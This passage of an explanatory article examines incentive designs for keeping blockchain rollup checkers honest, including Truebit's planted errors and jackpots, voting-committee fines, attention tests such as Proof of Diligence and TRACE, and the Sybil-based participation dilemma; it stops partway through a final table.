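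Reputation can also deter proposers. Rollup transactions are public, so anyone could discover a theft after the challenge window had closed. A well-known company would then have to answer to its customers and the courts, so cheating could be a bad choice even if nobody had been checking. Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because rollups had not let outsiders process transactions. Anyone can now post a result on OP Mainnet, including people with no reputation to lose.

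## Do deliberately planted errors keep checkers working?

If honest proposers make no errors, a protocol can order them to submit some wrong results on purpose. Checkers who can't tell which results these are risk missing the reward for finding an error whenever they skip a check. By checking, they also catch any genuine errors.

Planted checks are older than blockchains. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), Golle and Mironov considered projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life. Volunteers could claim credit for work they hadn't done. In Golle and Mironov's scheme, the organiser computes the results for a few random inputs in advance, then asks the volunteer to find the inputs that produce these results, called "ringers". A volunteer who does half of the work has about a one-in-two chance of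 finding each ringer. If there are ten ringers, the chance of finding them all is about one in 1,000.

Ringers need an organiser whom everyone trusts, and an open network has none. In the Truebit design that Teutsch and Reitwießner published in 2017, the proposers plant the errors themselves, at times chosen by lottery. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea to two Ethereum researchers, Vitalik Buterin and Vlad Zamfir.

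### How Truebit plants an error

Teutsch and Reitwießner arrive at this design through three ideas. The first is to pay people for checking, which attracts checkers but gives them no reason to do the work. The second is to pay only for finding errors, which motivates checkers only while they believe errors exist. The third is to pay for finding errors and make sure that some exist.

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues does not apply when errors are planted deliberately, because a checker who always reports "success" misses those errors even if every proposer is honest. Planted errors replace the occasional cheating that kept the checker working in Mamageishvili and Felten's game.

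Suppose Jordan wants to pay for a long computation. Truebit handles it in six steps.

1. Jordan posts the program and a reward for the answer, and pays a tax into a jackpot fund.
2. Proposers who have put down a deposit bid for the task, and one of them gets it. This proposer has already chosen a secret random number and posted its hash, so it can't change the number later.
3. The proposer runs the program and posts two hashes, one of the right answer and one of a wrong answer.
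4. Ethereum's next block appears. The proposer combines the block's hash with its secret number and hashes the two together. If the result is below a certain threshold, which happens once in 1,000 tasks on average, the proposer must put forward the wrong answer. Otherwise it puts forward the right one.
5. Checkers run the program and compare the hash of their own answer with the proposer's. To challenge, a checker posts the hash of an even number. A checker who found no error can post the hash of an odd number, so nobody can tell who is challenging until the checkers reveal their numbers.
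6. If anyone has challenged, the proposer reveals its secret number. If the error was planted, the challengers win a jackpot and the proposer reveals the right answer, so Jordan still gets it. If not, a dispute game decides who is right, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

The order of these steps keeps the draw unpredictable. Jordan can't design a task that will contain a planted error, because the block hash doesn't exist yet. The proposer can't accept only the tasks with planted errors, because it learns the outcome only after committing to its answers. The checkers can't work out the outcome without the secret number.

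### How large must the jackpot be?

Suppose a check costs $1 and a single checker examines every task. If the jackpot is *J*, the checker wins an average of *J*/1,000 per task, so *J* must be at least $1,000 to cover the cost. Truebit pays out no more than a third of its fund at a time, so the fund must hold at least $3,000. A task that costs $100 to check would need a jackpot of $100,000 and a fund of $300,000. The size of the fund therefore limits the size of the computations Truebit can secure.

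If the fund held exactly $3,000, one payout would reduce it to $2,000 and limit the next jackpot to $667, too little to justify spending $1 on a check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the tax needs to be between 500 and 5,000 percent of the cost of running the task. For a $1 task, Jordan would pay the proposer $1 and the fund between $5 and $50. At the lowest rate, the fund would need 200 such tasks to replace a $1,000 jackpot.

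The proposer receives no ordinary reward for a task with a planted error and could challenge its own answer to collect the jackpot, so Truebit automatically gives it a share. If that share counts like any other, a single outside checker is one of two challengers.

Sharing is expensive because Truebit shrinks the jackpot as the number of challengers grows. With *k* challengers, the total payout is

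*J* / 2ᵏ⁻¹

and they divide it equally. The table shows what this means for a $1 check.

| Challengers | Total payout | Share of each | Smallest *J* that repays each check | Fund required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *J* | *J* | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 2 | *J*/2 | *J*/4 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | *J*/4 | *J*/12 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 6 | *J*/32 | *J*/192 | $192,000 | $576,000 |

The table follows the paper's security analysis, in which all challengers together receive at most *J*/2ᵏ⁻¹. Another passage in the paper gives each challenger that full amount, which would halve the requirements for two challengers.

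The shrinking payout stops one party from posing as several to collect more of the jackpot. Suppose two challengers split a fixed $1,000 jackpot equally. One of them could pose as nine and take $900 instead of $500. Under Truebit's rule, each of the two gets $250. If one adds a second identity, the total payout falls from $500 to $250, and that challenger's two shares come to $167.

To estimate how safe the system is, Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that the tax supports six checkers per task and that an attacker controls a sixth of them. That leaves an average of five honest checkers per task. Because they choose tasks at random, the chance that no honest checker picks the attacker's task is less than e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent.

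Whether this deters the attacker depends on what a false result is worth. If it is worth $1 million, a 0.7 percent chance of success justifies risking a deposit of up to about $6,800. Truebit cannot determine the value of a false result elsewhere on Ethereum, so the paper leaves it to users to require larger deposits for tasks where that value is high. The paper concedes that no penalty can deter every attack of this kind.

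### Attacks on the lottery

Large jackpots also attract people who want to win them without checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner call forced errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel" and list attacks, several of which other people reported after the first version of the paper came out.

The most direct attack is to leak the draw. A proposer who wants a false result accepted can publish its secret number early, which shows that no error was planted. Checkers then expect no jackpot and may ignore the task. To deter this, the protocol gives half of the proposer's deposit to anyone who reports a leaked number, destroys the other half, and chooses a new proposer. But this punishes only a proposer who reveals the number itself. A proposer could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof that no error was planted, which would keep the number secret.

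A proposer might also always post wrong answers and challenge them under another name, hoping that one will coincide with a planted error. With a jackpot of $1,000, this brings in at most $1 per task on average. The proposer loses its deposit in the other 999 of every 1,000 cases, so a deposit only slightly larger than $1, plus the cost of the dispute games, makes the scheme unprofitable. Checkers who challenge every answer without checking lose money in the same way.

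Clément Lesaege pointed out that the proposer could try to influence the draw by paying miners to discard blocks that don't trigger a planted error. A miner who discards a block gives up its reward, so the scheme is profitable only if jackpots are large. The miners also need to know the secret number to recognise a useful block, and any of them could report the proposer for leaking it.

Other attacks exploit the two answers. When the lottery calls for an error, the proposer could submit the right answer anyway. Honest checkers would find no error, and the proposer would collect the whole jackpot. To prevent this, Truebit makes the proposer reveal its other answer, which must be different and open to challenge. Since only one answer can be right, the proposer would lose a challenge to the other.

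Sina Habibian and Harley Swick reported that the proposer could also prepare two wrong answers. Once the checkers exposed the planted error, the proposer would present the second answer as correct, and nobody could win a jackpot by checking it. In the revised protocol, checkers commit to challenging the first answer, the second or both before they know which one the proposer has put forward. Anyone who has challenged the second answer must then go through with the dispute.

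### When checkers join forces

Checkers can pool their work by sharing the errors they find. The shrinking payout makes it unprofitable for a pool to enter extra challenges, and the hidden numbers in step 5 keep outsiders from copying a challenge as soon as they see one.

But the shrinking payout also gives attackers a way to drive honest checkers away. An attacker can find a planted error and challenge it 100 times under different names, which reduces everyone's winnings to almost nothing. After a few disappointments, the other checkers may leave, and the attacker can post a false result unchecked. In response, Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that checkers keep choosing tasks at random as long as the tax can support them. This works only if enough checkers follow the advice after losing their jackpots.

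The attacker may not have to carry out the threat. In *Bootstrapping a stable computation token*, Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi (2019) describe an attacker who publicly promises to challenge certain tasks about 100 times whenever they contain a planted error. Checkers who believe this have no reason to look at those tasks. Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi credit several people, including the designers of Arbitrum, with identifying this weakness.

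They also describe an attack in which a user submits tasks whose input data nobody else can see, acts as both proposer and checker, and doubles the size of the task each time. When the lottery eventually selects a task for a planted error, the jackpot is proportional to that task's size and more than repays everything the attacker has spent. At one error per 1,000 tasks, though, the attacker would need extraordinary luck or money. After twenty doublings, the total cost would be about two million times that of the first task, with only a 2 percent chance of having hit a jackpot.

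### Steadier pay

The 2019 paper proposes replacing the jackpot fund with newly created tokens. Users would pay for computation in one token, which the protocol would destroy, and checkers would receive another called TRU. This would remove the fund's limit on task size and avoid what the paper calls a "jackpot spiral", in which a fall in the token's price makes jackpots too small for some tasks. Applications that depend on those tasks then stop working, and the price falls further.

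New tokens don't make a checker's income steadier. A checker who checks 1,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of never encountering a planted error. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, expect this uncertainty to push checkers into pools that share their winnings, much as Bitcoin miners do. Pool members may stop checking each other's work, and a false answer from one of them could go unchallenged.

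Their alternative protocol, which uses no planted errors, randomly selects at least two proposers for each task. They split the fee equally if they agree. If they disagree, a dispute game decides which of them is right. Each proposer must also submit evidence from the intermediate steps of its own computation, mixed with a secret, so that it can't copy another's answer.

The original Truebit ruled out multiple proposers because they would let people win the jackpot without checking. If two proposers posted different answers to the same task, anyone could see that one was wrong and challenge both without running the program. A system without planted errors has no jackpot, so it doesn't have this problem.

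If an attacker controls a sixth of the accounts, its chance of filling both places is 1/36, or 2.8 percent. With three proposers, the chance falls below 0.5 percent. Koch and Reitwießner therefore argue that three proposers provide about as much security as the original design's proposer and six checkers, while repeating the work far fewer times.

Under the original design, an attacker can't tell whether anyone is checking, so it risks its deposit with every false answer. Under the newer design, it can see when its own accounts have filled every place, so it can wait until then to give a false answer and answer honestly in the meantime. With two proposers, an attacker that submitted its own tasks would need about 36 attempts on average to fill every place.

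At that point only an outside challenger could stop it, and outsiders earn nothing for checking correct results. Koch and Reitwießner expect one of the conspirators to betray the rest by challenging under another name and taking part of their deposits. This protection fails if one person controls all the accounts. They also acknowledge that any pools that do form may be more dangerous under their scheme, because it gives checkers less reason to double-check a result.

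### What became of Truebit?

Koch and Reitwießner thought only observation could settle which scheme was better. An early version of the TrueBit Foundation's code included a jackpot manager and could record that a forced error had occurred. According to Rekt's *Big if TrueBit*, Truebit announced that its system had gone live on Ethereum's main network on 26 April 2021.

Truebit's *Glossary* describes a simpler payment scheme for that version. Users paid a "verifier tax", which the checkers of each task split equally, and the checkers also received a temporary subsidy. The glossary doesn't mention jackpots or forced errors, although the contracts may still have contained them. If they didn't, Truebit had gone back to the first of its three ideas, paying people for checking. The number of checkers was unlimited, so an equal split would have rewarded anyone who posed as several.

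Participation was less open than in the original design. In its *FAQ*, Truebit told prospective users, proposers and checkers to request access through a contact form, and the setup guide included a step for buying a licence to act as a proposer.

The company now encourages everyone to move to a newer system, Truebit Verify. Several computers run each computation, and if their answers differ, a computer that Truebit controls runs it again to determine which was wrong. The company therefore settles disputes, a job the original design gave to Ethereum's miners.

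On 8 January 2026, attackers took 8,535 ETH, worth about $26.6 million, from the older system, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) traced the theft to an arithmetic error in the contract that sold TRU tokens. A very large number wrapped around to a small one, so the attackers could buy tokens for little or nothing and sell them back at the normal price.

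The theft shows the danger of paying checkers in a project's own token, though it had nothing to do with planted errors. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026) reports that TRU fell from $0.16 to $0.000000018. At the old price, 6,250 TRU were worth $1,000, enough to repay the lone checker in the first example. After the fall, they were worth about a hundredth of a cent.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people checked Truebit's results or how often they found a planted error. Truebit's years on Ethereum therefore provide little evidence about whether planted errors keep checkers working.

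### Fining voters who miss the error

Truebit can't fine a checker for staying silent, because it has no record of who was supposed to be checking. Networks with voting committees do have one, and can fine members who vote for an invalid block. Reynouard and colleagues studied the effects of adding fines and planted errors to such a network.

In this version of equilibrium, each rational member chooses the strategy with the highest payoff when the Byzantine members do the worst they can. The member assumes that altruists follow the protocol and that other rational members play their equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium is locally stable if it still holds after small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational members. It is globally stable if it holds for all numbers below certain thresholds.

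The paper finds that honest checking is almost never an equilibrium in a standard voting protocol, and never a stable one. Fines make honest checking locally stable, and adding planted errors to the fines makes it globally stable.

Fines alone may not be enough to keep members checking. Suppose a check costs 1 and the fine for approving an invalid block is 20. If a Byzantine member might propose an invalid block, the worst outcome of skipping is a loss of 20, so a rational member checks. If there are no Byzantine members, every block is valid and skipping costs nothing. Now suppose the protocol is designed to make one block in ten invalid. Skipping then costs an average of 2 per block, more than checking does, even if nobody is malicious.

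Reynouard and his co-authors see global stability as an advantage over the list of checkers in Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues' model, which works only when the number of Byzantine members is known.

Members could try to discipline each other without fines by blocking the chain for a few rounds whenever someone skips a check. But Byzantine members could trigger this punishment whenever they liked by pretending to be lazy. Groups that agree not to check are a harder problem. If part of each fine goes to the accuser, members of such a group have a reason to betray each other, but only if they interact just once. Over repeated rounds, the group can exclude a traitor, who then loses the future benefits of membership.

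The worst-case assumption probably makes rational members more careful than they would be in practice. A validator who cares about average profit may ignore an attack that almost never happens, however large the fine. Planted errors still work on such a validator if the fine multiplied by the rate of planted errors exceeds the cost of a check. At Truebit's rate of one in 1,000, the fine for missing an error would have to exceed $1,000 to justify a $1 check.

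Unlike jackpots, fines don't require a fund, and the incentive they create doesn't shrink as the committee grows, because a careless voter pays the full amount no matter how many others checked. But fines can also penalize an honest validator whose software is faulty. The network also needs a way to discard a planted block that the committee approves. Truebit's proposer keeps the right answer in reserve for this, but the planted blocks that Alharby and colleagues simulated had no backup.

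## Can validators be made to prove that they did the work?

An attention test gives a diligent validator something to report even when every result is correct, so there is no need to plant errors for it to find. From time to time, the validator must post an answer that it can work out only from the finished computation, and it loses money if the answer is wrong or missing. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues doesn't apply because the validator must report more than "success" or "fail".

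*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Felten's 2019 post *Cheater checking*. The post proposed an "attention game" for Arbitrum in which verifiers who don't take part may lose money. The second half of Mamageishvili and Felten's 2023 paper works out the incentives and gives a protocol.

### A lottery hidden in the result

If the proposer published its result straight away, a lazy validator could answer any question about it by copying. So in Mamageishvili and Felten's protocol, the proposer first posts only a hash that commits it to the result. A validator that has run the computation can recompute this hash and dispute it if it's wrong. The result also determines which validators have to respond.

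Each validator has a private number *k* and publishes *g*ᵏ, where *g* is a public number. For each result, the proposer picks a secret random number *r* and publishes *g*ʳ. The proposer and the validator can each compute *g*ʳᵏ from their own secret and the other's published number, and nobody else can. Suppose they keep only remainders after division by 23, with *g* = 5, *r* = 6 and *k* = 15. The proposer publishes 8 and the validator publishes 19. The proposer then raises 19 to the 6th power, the validator raises 8 to the 15th, and both get 2. Real systems use far larger numbers so that outsiders can't find the secrets by trial and error.

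The validator then hashes this shared number together with its own result of the computation. If the hash falls below a threshold, the validator must post a short transaction. Otherwise it must post nothing. If the threshold is set so that one hash in 1,000 falls below it, each validator has to respond to about one result in 1,000, and a validator that hasn't done the computation can't tell which. Posting every time doesn't help, because responding when no response is required also counts as wrong.

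After the response period, the proposer can accuse a validator by revealing *r*, which lets a smart contract repeat the calculation. If the accusation is correct, the validator loses its deposit. Half goes to the proposer, and the protocol destroys the rest. The contract ignores accusations from a proposer whose own result turns out to be false, so a validator can't lose its deposit for disagreeing with a false result.

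### When does it always pay to check?

Let *C* be the cost of checking a result, *c* the cost of posting a response, *p* the payment for a correct response and *L* the deposit at stake. *P* is the probability that a given result requires a response. A validator that checks expects to earn

−*C* + *P*(*p* − *c*)

and one that skips expects −*PL*. Checking is the better choice when

*P* > *C* / (*p* − *c* + *L*)

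This condition doesn't depend on how often the proposer cheats or how many other validators check, so a validator should check even if it is certain that the result is correct. Everyone always checking is therefore a pure equilibrium, which was impossible when the only reward came from a dishonest proposer's deposit.

Suppose a check costs $1, a response costs 50 cents to post and earns $1,572, and the deposit is $100,000. Testing a validator on about one result in 100,000, or once every 11 or 12 years at one result per hour, would then be enough to make checking better than skipping. But the validator would spend $1 per result and earn less than 2 cents on average, so nobody would sign up. The payments must also cover the cost of checking and the interest the deposit could have earned elsewhere, which is 57 cents an hour at 5 percent a year. This requires testing each validator on about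 one result in 1,000. The network then pays each of them about $13,800 a year, or $1.57 per result. In the earlier game with one checker and no tests, thefts and delays cost users about $10 per result, so within this model testing one validator is worth the money.

Mamageishvili and Felten find that the protocol costs least to run with no deposits, very rare tests and very large payments. If a correct response earned $10,000, testing one result in 10,000 would be enough, and the network would spend only about $1 per result on each validator. But a validator that checked one result an hour for a year would have a 42 percent chance of earning nothing, much like a checker who depends on Truebit's jackpots. The network would also need $10,000 ready whenever a test came up.

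### Secrets from the middle of the computation

The final result is a weak test of whether a validator did the work, because it fits into a short hash that is the same for everyone. Two other designs use the execution trace, a record of the intermediate states a computer passes through while running the transactions. Ordinary node software doesn't publish this trace.

The earlier of the two is part of Flow, a blockchain developed by Dapper Labs. *Flow* (Hentschel, Zamski and colleagues, 2019) divides the work among several kinds of node. Consensus nodes set the order of the transactions, a few powerful execution nodes run them, and many smaller verification nodes re-execute randomly chosen pieces called chunks. Consensus nodes normally don't run anything, so they need another way to check whether a verification node has re-executed its chunks.

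A verification node derives a secret from the trace of each chunk, for example by hashing the contents of the processor's registers at every step. It generates a key pair from this secret, signs its own identity with the private key, and publishes the signature and the public key. Two nodes that ran the same chunk get the same keys, so a consensus node can check the verification node's signature against the execution node's public key. Copying another node's signature doesn't help a lazy node, because that signature is for the other node's identity and doesn't reveal the private key.

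The consensus nodes accept a result after more than two-thirds of the verification nodes have approved it with valid proofs. They can also take the deposits of nodes that break the rules. Hentschel and his co-authors assume that payments and penalties are adequate but don't say how large they should be.

In their example, 1,000 verification nodes share a block of 1,000 chunks, and each checks 42 of them. If 667 of the nodes are honest, the chance that none of them checks a false chunk is less than one in a billion. This calculation assumes that the 667 really run their chunks, so it depends on the proofs being reliable.

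Proof of Diligence, designed by Sheng and colleagues, applies a similar idea to optimistic rollups. Its validators, called watchtowers, run the rollup's transactions and compute two Merkle roots, one for the new balances and one for the execution trace. A watchtower feeds both roots and its private key into a verifiable random function, which returns a random-looking number between 0 and 1 and a proof that the number was computed correctly. If the number is below a threshold, the watchtower can post it and claim a bounty. The threshold rises with the watchtower's deposit. In the paper's example, ten watchtowers with equal deposits each win about one time in five, so the bounty must be at least five times the cost of a check.

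The contract that pays the bounty can't check whether the roots are right, because it doesn't run the transactions, so other watchtowers that have computed the same roots have to dispute false claims. The loser of a dispute forfeits its deposit, and the winner earns more than a check costs. A lazy watchtower that makes up a root therefore risks its deposit if even one other watchtower is diligent. If all the others are lazy, checking pays especially well, because a diligent watchtower can win disputes over their false claims. Sheng and colleagues prove that checking is the best choice whatever the others do, provided that the watchtowers don't cooperate.

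Their estimate of the rewards is too optimistic. They put the cost of running a batch of 200 transactions at 0.6 cents and the bounty at 3 cents. With 700,000 batches a year, they calculate that a watchtower would earn a 6 percent return on about $56,000. But they subtract the running cost only for the batches in which the watchtower wins the bounty. It has to run every batch, and the cost of doing so uses up nearly all its income. The bounty would have to be about 5.4 cents to produce a 6 percent return.

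The estimate also leaves out the fee for claiming a bounty. In the authors' trial, a claim used 380,000 gas on average. At the 12 gwei per unit that Jordan paid, and at the price of ETH in January 2026, the fee comes to about $14, several hundred times the bounty. To cover it, watchtowers would have to claim much larger bounties much less often.

### Testing one validator at a time

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a simpler protocol, the Randomized Attention Test. The proposer posts the Merkle root of the new balances as usual. A contract on Ethereum combines this root with a recent block hash to decide whether to hold a test and which validator to test. Before a deadline, that validator must post the two hashes directly below the root of the tree. The contract hashes them together and compares the result with the root.

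A validator pays a fine if it misses the deadline and earns only its regular fee if it passes. If the two hashes don't produce the root, either the validator or the proposer has the wrong balances, and a dispute game determines which one.

The time between two results is called an epoch. If the contract holds a test in a fraction *a* of epochs, chooses among *N* validators and charges a fine *F*, a validator does best to check when

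*C* ≤ *a* × *F* / *N*

Lee estimates that running a full node costs about $220 a month for Arbitrum, $268 for OP Mainnet and $520 for Base, and uses $600 to be cautious. With epochs of ten minutes, this is 14 cents per epoch. For ten validators and a fine of $498, a test in 0.28 percent of epochs is then enough, or about one test every two and a half days for the whole network. Each validator would face one about every 25 days. (The paper gives 75 days, which would be right for a monthly cost of $200.)

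Lee concludes from such figures that fines under $1,000 and tests in under 1 percent of epochs can keep validators attentive. This holds only for fairly small groups. With a $1,000 fine, tests in 1 percent of epochs are enough for 72 validators, but 100 validators would need them in 1.4 percent. If the rollup posted a result every hour, as Arbitrum does, checking would cost 83 cents per epoch, and the same fine and testing rate would be enough for only 12 validators. A larger fine would work for larger groups, but each validator would need a deposit big enough to cover it.

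The model also assumes that online validators have run the computation and that offline validators fail the test. It leaves out a validator that stays online and gets the answer from somebody else. Lee assumes that dispute games always reach the right outcome, but warns that passing a test doesn't show that a validator could win a dispute. In 2024, the optimistic rollup Kroma had trouble with a misconfigured program of the kind that disputes rely on.

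A proposer may be able to influence the draw, since it chooses when to post the root. Lee shows that avoiding a test on a false result doesn't help the proposer, because validators who are checking anyway will notice the fraud. A proposer could do more damage by avoiding tests for months before posting a false result. Once validators saw that the tests had stopped, they would have little reason to keep checking.

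### Proving knowledge of the whole trace

TRACE, which Pranay Anchuri of Offchain Labs designed, requires a node to prove that it knows every value in the trace. In the version that Anchuri and colleagues describe for Arbitrum, a node that runs a block gets a trace and a short commitment to it, which works like a fingerprint. The blockchain already stores the correct commitment, so a contract can check a node's proof against it without waiting for another validator to object.

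The node makes the proof by repeatedly folding the trace in half. As a simplified example, suppose the trace is 3, 1, 4, 2 and the first challenge is 10. The node multiplies the second half by 10 and adds it to the first, which gives 43 and 21. If the next challenge is 5, it adds 5 × 21 to 43 and gets 148. In each round it also publishes values that let others verify the folding without seeing the trace. The challenges come from a hash that includes the node's public key, so two nodes with the same trace produce different proofs. A trace of about a million values takes 20 rounds.

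A hash of the finished proof determines whether the node may claim a reward, so the node has to make a proof for each block before it learns whether it has won. If it skips a block, it pays no fine and only gives up its chance of a reward.

These proofs are expensive. Arbitrum produces four blocks per second, and with traces of a million values, the proofs for one hour of blocks take 2.9 hours to compute on a single machine. A node would need about three such machines to keep up. Anchuri and his co-authors estimate that the proofs would add 91 cents an hour to the $1 an hour it costs to run a node, nearly doubling the total. They accept this expense partly because it discourages operators from registering many identities.

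### What would a copier need?

Most of these designs tie the answer to a validator's key, so nobody can reuse another validator's posted answer. But a validator that has done the work can still give a lazy validator what it needs to produce its own answer.

| Design | What the lazy validator needs | What discourages sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Mamageishvili and Felten | the hidden result | no specific measure |
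| Flow | the secret from each chunk | no protection against active collusion |
| Proof of Diligence | two Merkle roots | rewards for whistleblowers |
| Randomized Attention Test | two hashes | no specific measure |
| TRACE | the whole trace or a finished proof | the size of the trace |

The Randomized Attention Test is the easiest to pass without doing the work. A Merkle proof for any single balance includes one of the two hashes below the root and enough information to calculate the other. Many public nodes supply such proofs on request, so a lazy validator may not need an accomplice. Passing the test shows that the validator has both hashes, which it could have got without running any transactions or storing the other balances.

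In Flow and in Mamageishvili and Felten's protocol, the party being checked knows the answers to the validators' tests. A dishonest execution node or proposer could give them to lazy validators, who could then pass without checking the result. Hentschel and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't protect against collusion between an execution node and a verification node. The proofs do stop a verification node that acts alone from approving a result without running the computation.

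Proof of Diligence relies on money to deter sharing. Sheng and his co-authors consider a group in which all watchtowers agree on a made-up trace root and put down deposits that they lose if they break the agreement. They all collect bounties without running the transactions, and earn more than they would by checking. To break up such groups, Sheng and his co-authors offer a reward to the first watchtower that secretly reports the correct root. In their example, the reward must exceed about 120,000 times the cost of a check, mainly because settling the dispute is so expensive. At 0.6 cents per check, that is about $720. The other members must also be unable to find out who reported them.

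A watchtower could instead do the work and sell the correct root to the others for less than the cost of a check. Because the root is correct, a whistleblower would have nothing false to report. Sheng and colleagues prove that this arrangement has no pure equilibrium, because if everyone bought the root, the seller could skip the work and sell a made-up one. That doesn't rule out a mixed equilibrium in which the seller usually does the work and the others usually buy. Anchuri and colleagues object that the design proves that a watchtower knows the root, which it can copy, but not that it knows the trace.

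TRACE makes copying harder because a validator who copies needs the trace, and a short hash is no longer enough. If each value takes 32 bytes, a trace of a million values is about 34 megabytes, and an hour of blocks is roughly 480 gigabytes. Anchuri argues that nobody will buy traces once sending them costs more than the expected reward. This argument is weaker for machines in the same data centre, where moving data can be very cheap.

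A lazy node may not need the trace. In the version that Anchuri and colleagues describe, the proof depends on the node's public key, and the private key is needed only for the final signature. Another operator could run the block once, make a proof for the lazy node's public key and sell it to the node to sign. The seller would still spend 91 cents an hour on proofs for each customer, but the customer would save the $1 an hour for its own node. A valid claim therefore proves that somebody had the trace, but not that the registered validator ran the block.

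None of the five designs can prove that a validator did the work itself. If ten validators buy their answers from one operator, they may pass every test, but the network has only one checker. If that operator stops working or joins a fraud, none of the ten will have its own result to compare with the proposer's.

### Have any of these tests been used?

Proof of Diligence reached a public trial, in which ten operators on three continents ran watchtowers for the test versions of OP Mainnet and Base on Goerli, an Ethereum test network that has since closed. The watchtower program used at most about 10 percent of a small machine's processor, in addition to the load from the rollup node that each operator needed anyway. It produced a trace for only the second-to-last block in each epoch, to avoid running everything twice.

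The trial showed that the software worked, but it couldn't test the incentives. The contract counted bounties instead of paying them, so operators had no bounty money to gain by checking. They also faced no penalty for posting a false claim, because the authors had not yet built the parts that would raise an alarm or settle a dispute over one.

Lee's paper doesn't report an implementation of the Randomized Attention Test. For TRACE, Anchuri and colleagues timed the main calculation on one machine and extrapolated to the longest traces. Their figures are estimates for Arbitrum, which doesn't yet require these proofs.

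Of the five designs, only Flow's belongs to a live blockchain. Hentschel and colleagues found in an early benchmark that one processor core could verify all the proofs for a block in about a second. Ben Youssef and Wahby (2023), in *Specialized Proof of Confidential Knowledge (SPoCK)*, later designed a shorter, more efficient version and proved it secure under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. It is unclear whether consensus nodes on the live network reject approvals that lack a valid proof.

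## What if one party poses as many checkers?

TRACE and Proof of Diligence pay every registered identity that gives a valid answer. An operator with ten registered keys can run a block once and use the result to answer for all ten. The operator passes every test without copying anyone else's work, but the network pays ten rewards for a single check.

Payment per identity favours this operator over a newcomer. The operator has already run the block, so adding an identity takes it little extra work, while a newcomer has to run the block first. Any reward large enough to attract a newcomer therefore attracts this operator even more. One possible remedy is to pay each identity less as the number of identities grows, as Truebit's jackpot rule does.

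### Driving out the other checkers

In *Arbitrum*, the paper that introduced the system of that name, Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) argue that this remedy can fail when the same parties meet repeatedly. They call the problem the participation dilemma.

In their game, each player can pay 1 to check a result and then claim the reward under as many identities as it likes. If there are *m* identities in total, each receives

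*c* × 2⁻ᵐ

The designer chooses *c* to attract a certain number of checkers. In an example meant to attract two, *c* is 4.5.

| Identities in total | Reward for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 0.28 |

In a single round, nobody gains by posing as several checkers. Two separate checkers each receive 1.125 and keep 0.125 after paying for the check. A third would receive only 0.5625, so it stays out. If one of the two adds a second identity, it still receives 1.125 in total (2 × 0.5625). With a third identity, its total would fall to 0.84. The paper says that any extra identity reduces a player's income, but under this rule a second one leaves it unchanged.

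Now suppose the game repeats, and player 1 claims under two identities in every round. Player 2 stays out if it saw two identities in both of the previous two rounds, and joins otherwise. Player 1 collects 2.25 per round and keeps 1.25. If it dropped one identity, it would still collect 2.25 in that round, but player 2 would join for the next two rounds, and player 1 would keep only 0.125 in each. Player 2 can't profit by joining earlier, because it would lose 0.4375 as the third identity. Since neither player gains by changing strategy, the network keeps paying for two checkers when only one is checking.

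Kalodner and colleagues prove that this can happen under any rule that makes extra identities unprofitable in a single round. If *f*(*m*) is the reward per identity, such a rule satisfies

*l* × *f*(*k* + *l*) ≤ *f*(*k* + 1)

for a player with *l* identities when the others have *k*. The theorem says that every such rule has an equilibrium in the repeated game in which only one player ever checks, provided that players care almost as much about future rounds as about the present one. The lone player uses as many identities as the reward can support, and the others would join for a long time if it used fewer.

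A harsher rule doesn't prevent this. Under Truebit's rule, each of two claimants gets a quarter of what a lone claimant would. Suppose a lone claimant gets 6. A checker who claims under two identities collects 3 and keeps 2 after paying 1 to check. With one identity it would keep 5, but a rival could then join, and each of them would keep only 0.5. Dropping the extra identity gains the checker 3 in the round before the rival joins, then loses it 1.5 in each round the rival stays. If the rival would stay for three rounds or more, the checker earns more by continuing to pose as two.

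The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Kalodner and colleagues point out that the repeated game has many equilibria and don't predict which one players will reach. The proof also relies on the other players' threat to join for many rounds, even if the lone player has gone back to its full set of identities and joining would lose them money. A Nash equilibrium allows this threat because nobody has to carry it out.

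The paper considers a defence that relies on each party being able to check only some of the tasks in a round, so that other checkers can find tasks without rivals. A large operator can probably check them all, though, so the designer would have to add dummy tasks that look real and pay for those too. In simulations, the cost grew in proportion to the number of tasks one party could handle. An attacker could also concentrate its identities on the one contract it wanted to cheat.

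The original Arbitrum did not pay for participation. Whoever created a contract named its managers, and users were supposed to rely on the contract only if they trusted at least one manager. A party gained nothing by posing as several managers, but users had to know whom they were trusting.

### How many independent operators can a reward support?

Kalodner's game assumes that extra identities are free. In October 2026, Anchuri and colleagues worked out what happens if each one has a cost. Let *c* be the hourly cost of running a node and *d* the hourly cost of each identity. Suppose *A* operators have one identity each and share a total reward *G* equally. For each of them to break even,

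*G* / *A* ≥ *c* + *d*

An operator that adds a second identity gets two shares out of *A* + 1 and pays *d* more. This is not worthwhile if

2*G* / (*A* + 1) − *G* / *A* ≤ *d*

Both conditions can hold only if

*A* ≤ 1 + 2*d* / *c*

The limit also applies if the total reward rises with the number of identities, because adding one is then even more profitable.

For Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, the paper puts *c* at $1 an hour and *d* at 91 cents, nearly all of it for TRACE proofs. The limit is then 2.82, which allows two operators. Three operators would need a total of at least $5.73 an hour to break even. If one of them added a second identity, it would receive half of that total, about $2.87, and pay $2.82. The other two would each receive $1.43, less than their costs of $1.91, and would have reason to leave.

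The network can make identities more expensive by requiring proofs about a longer execution trace.

| Values in the trace | Machines per identity | Hourly cost of an identity | Most independent operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁸ (262,144) | 0.8 | $0.26 | 1 |
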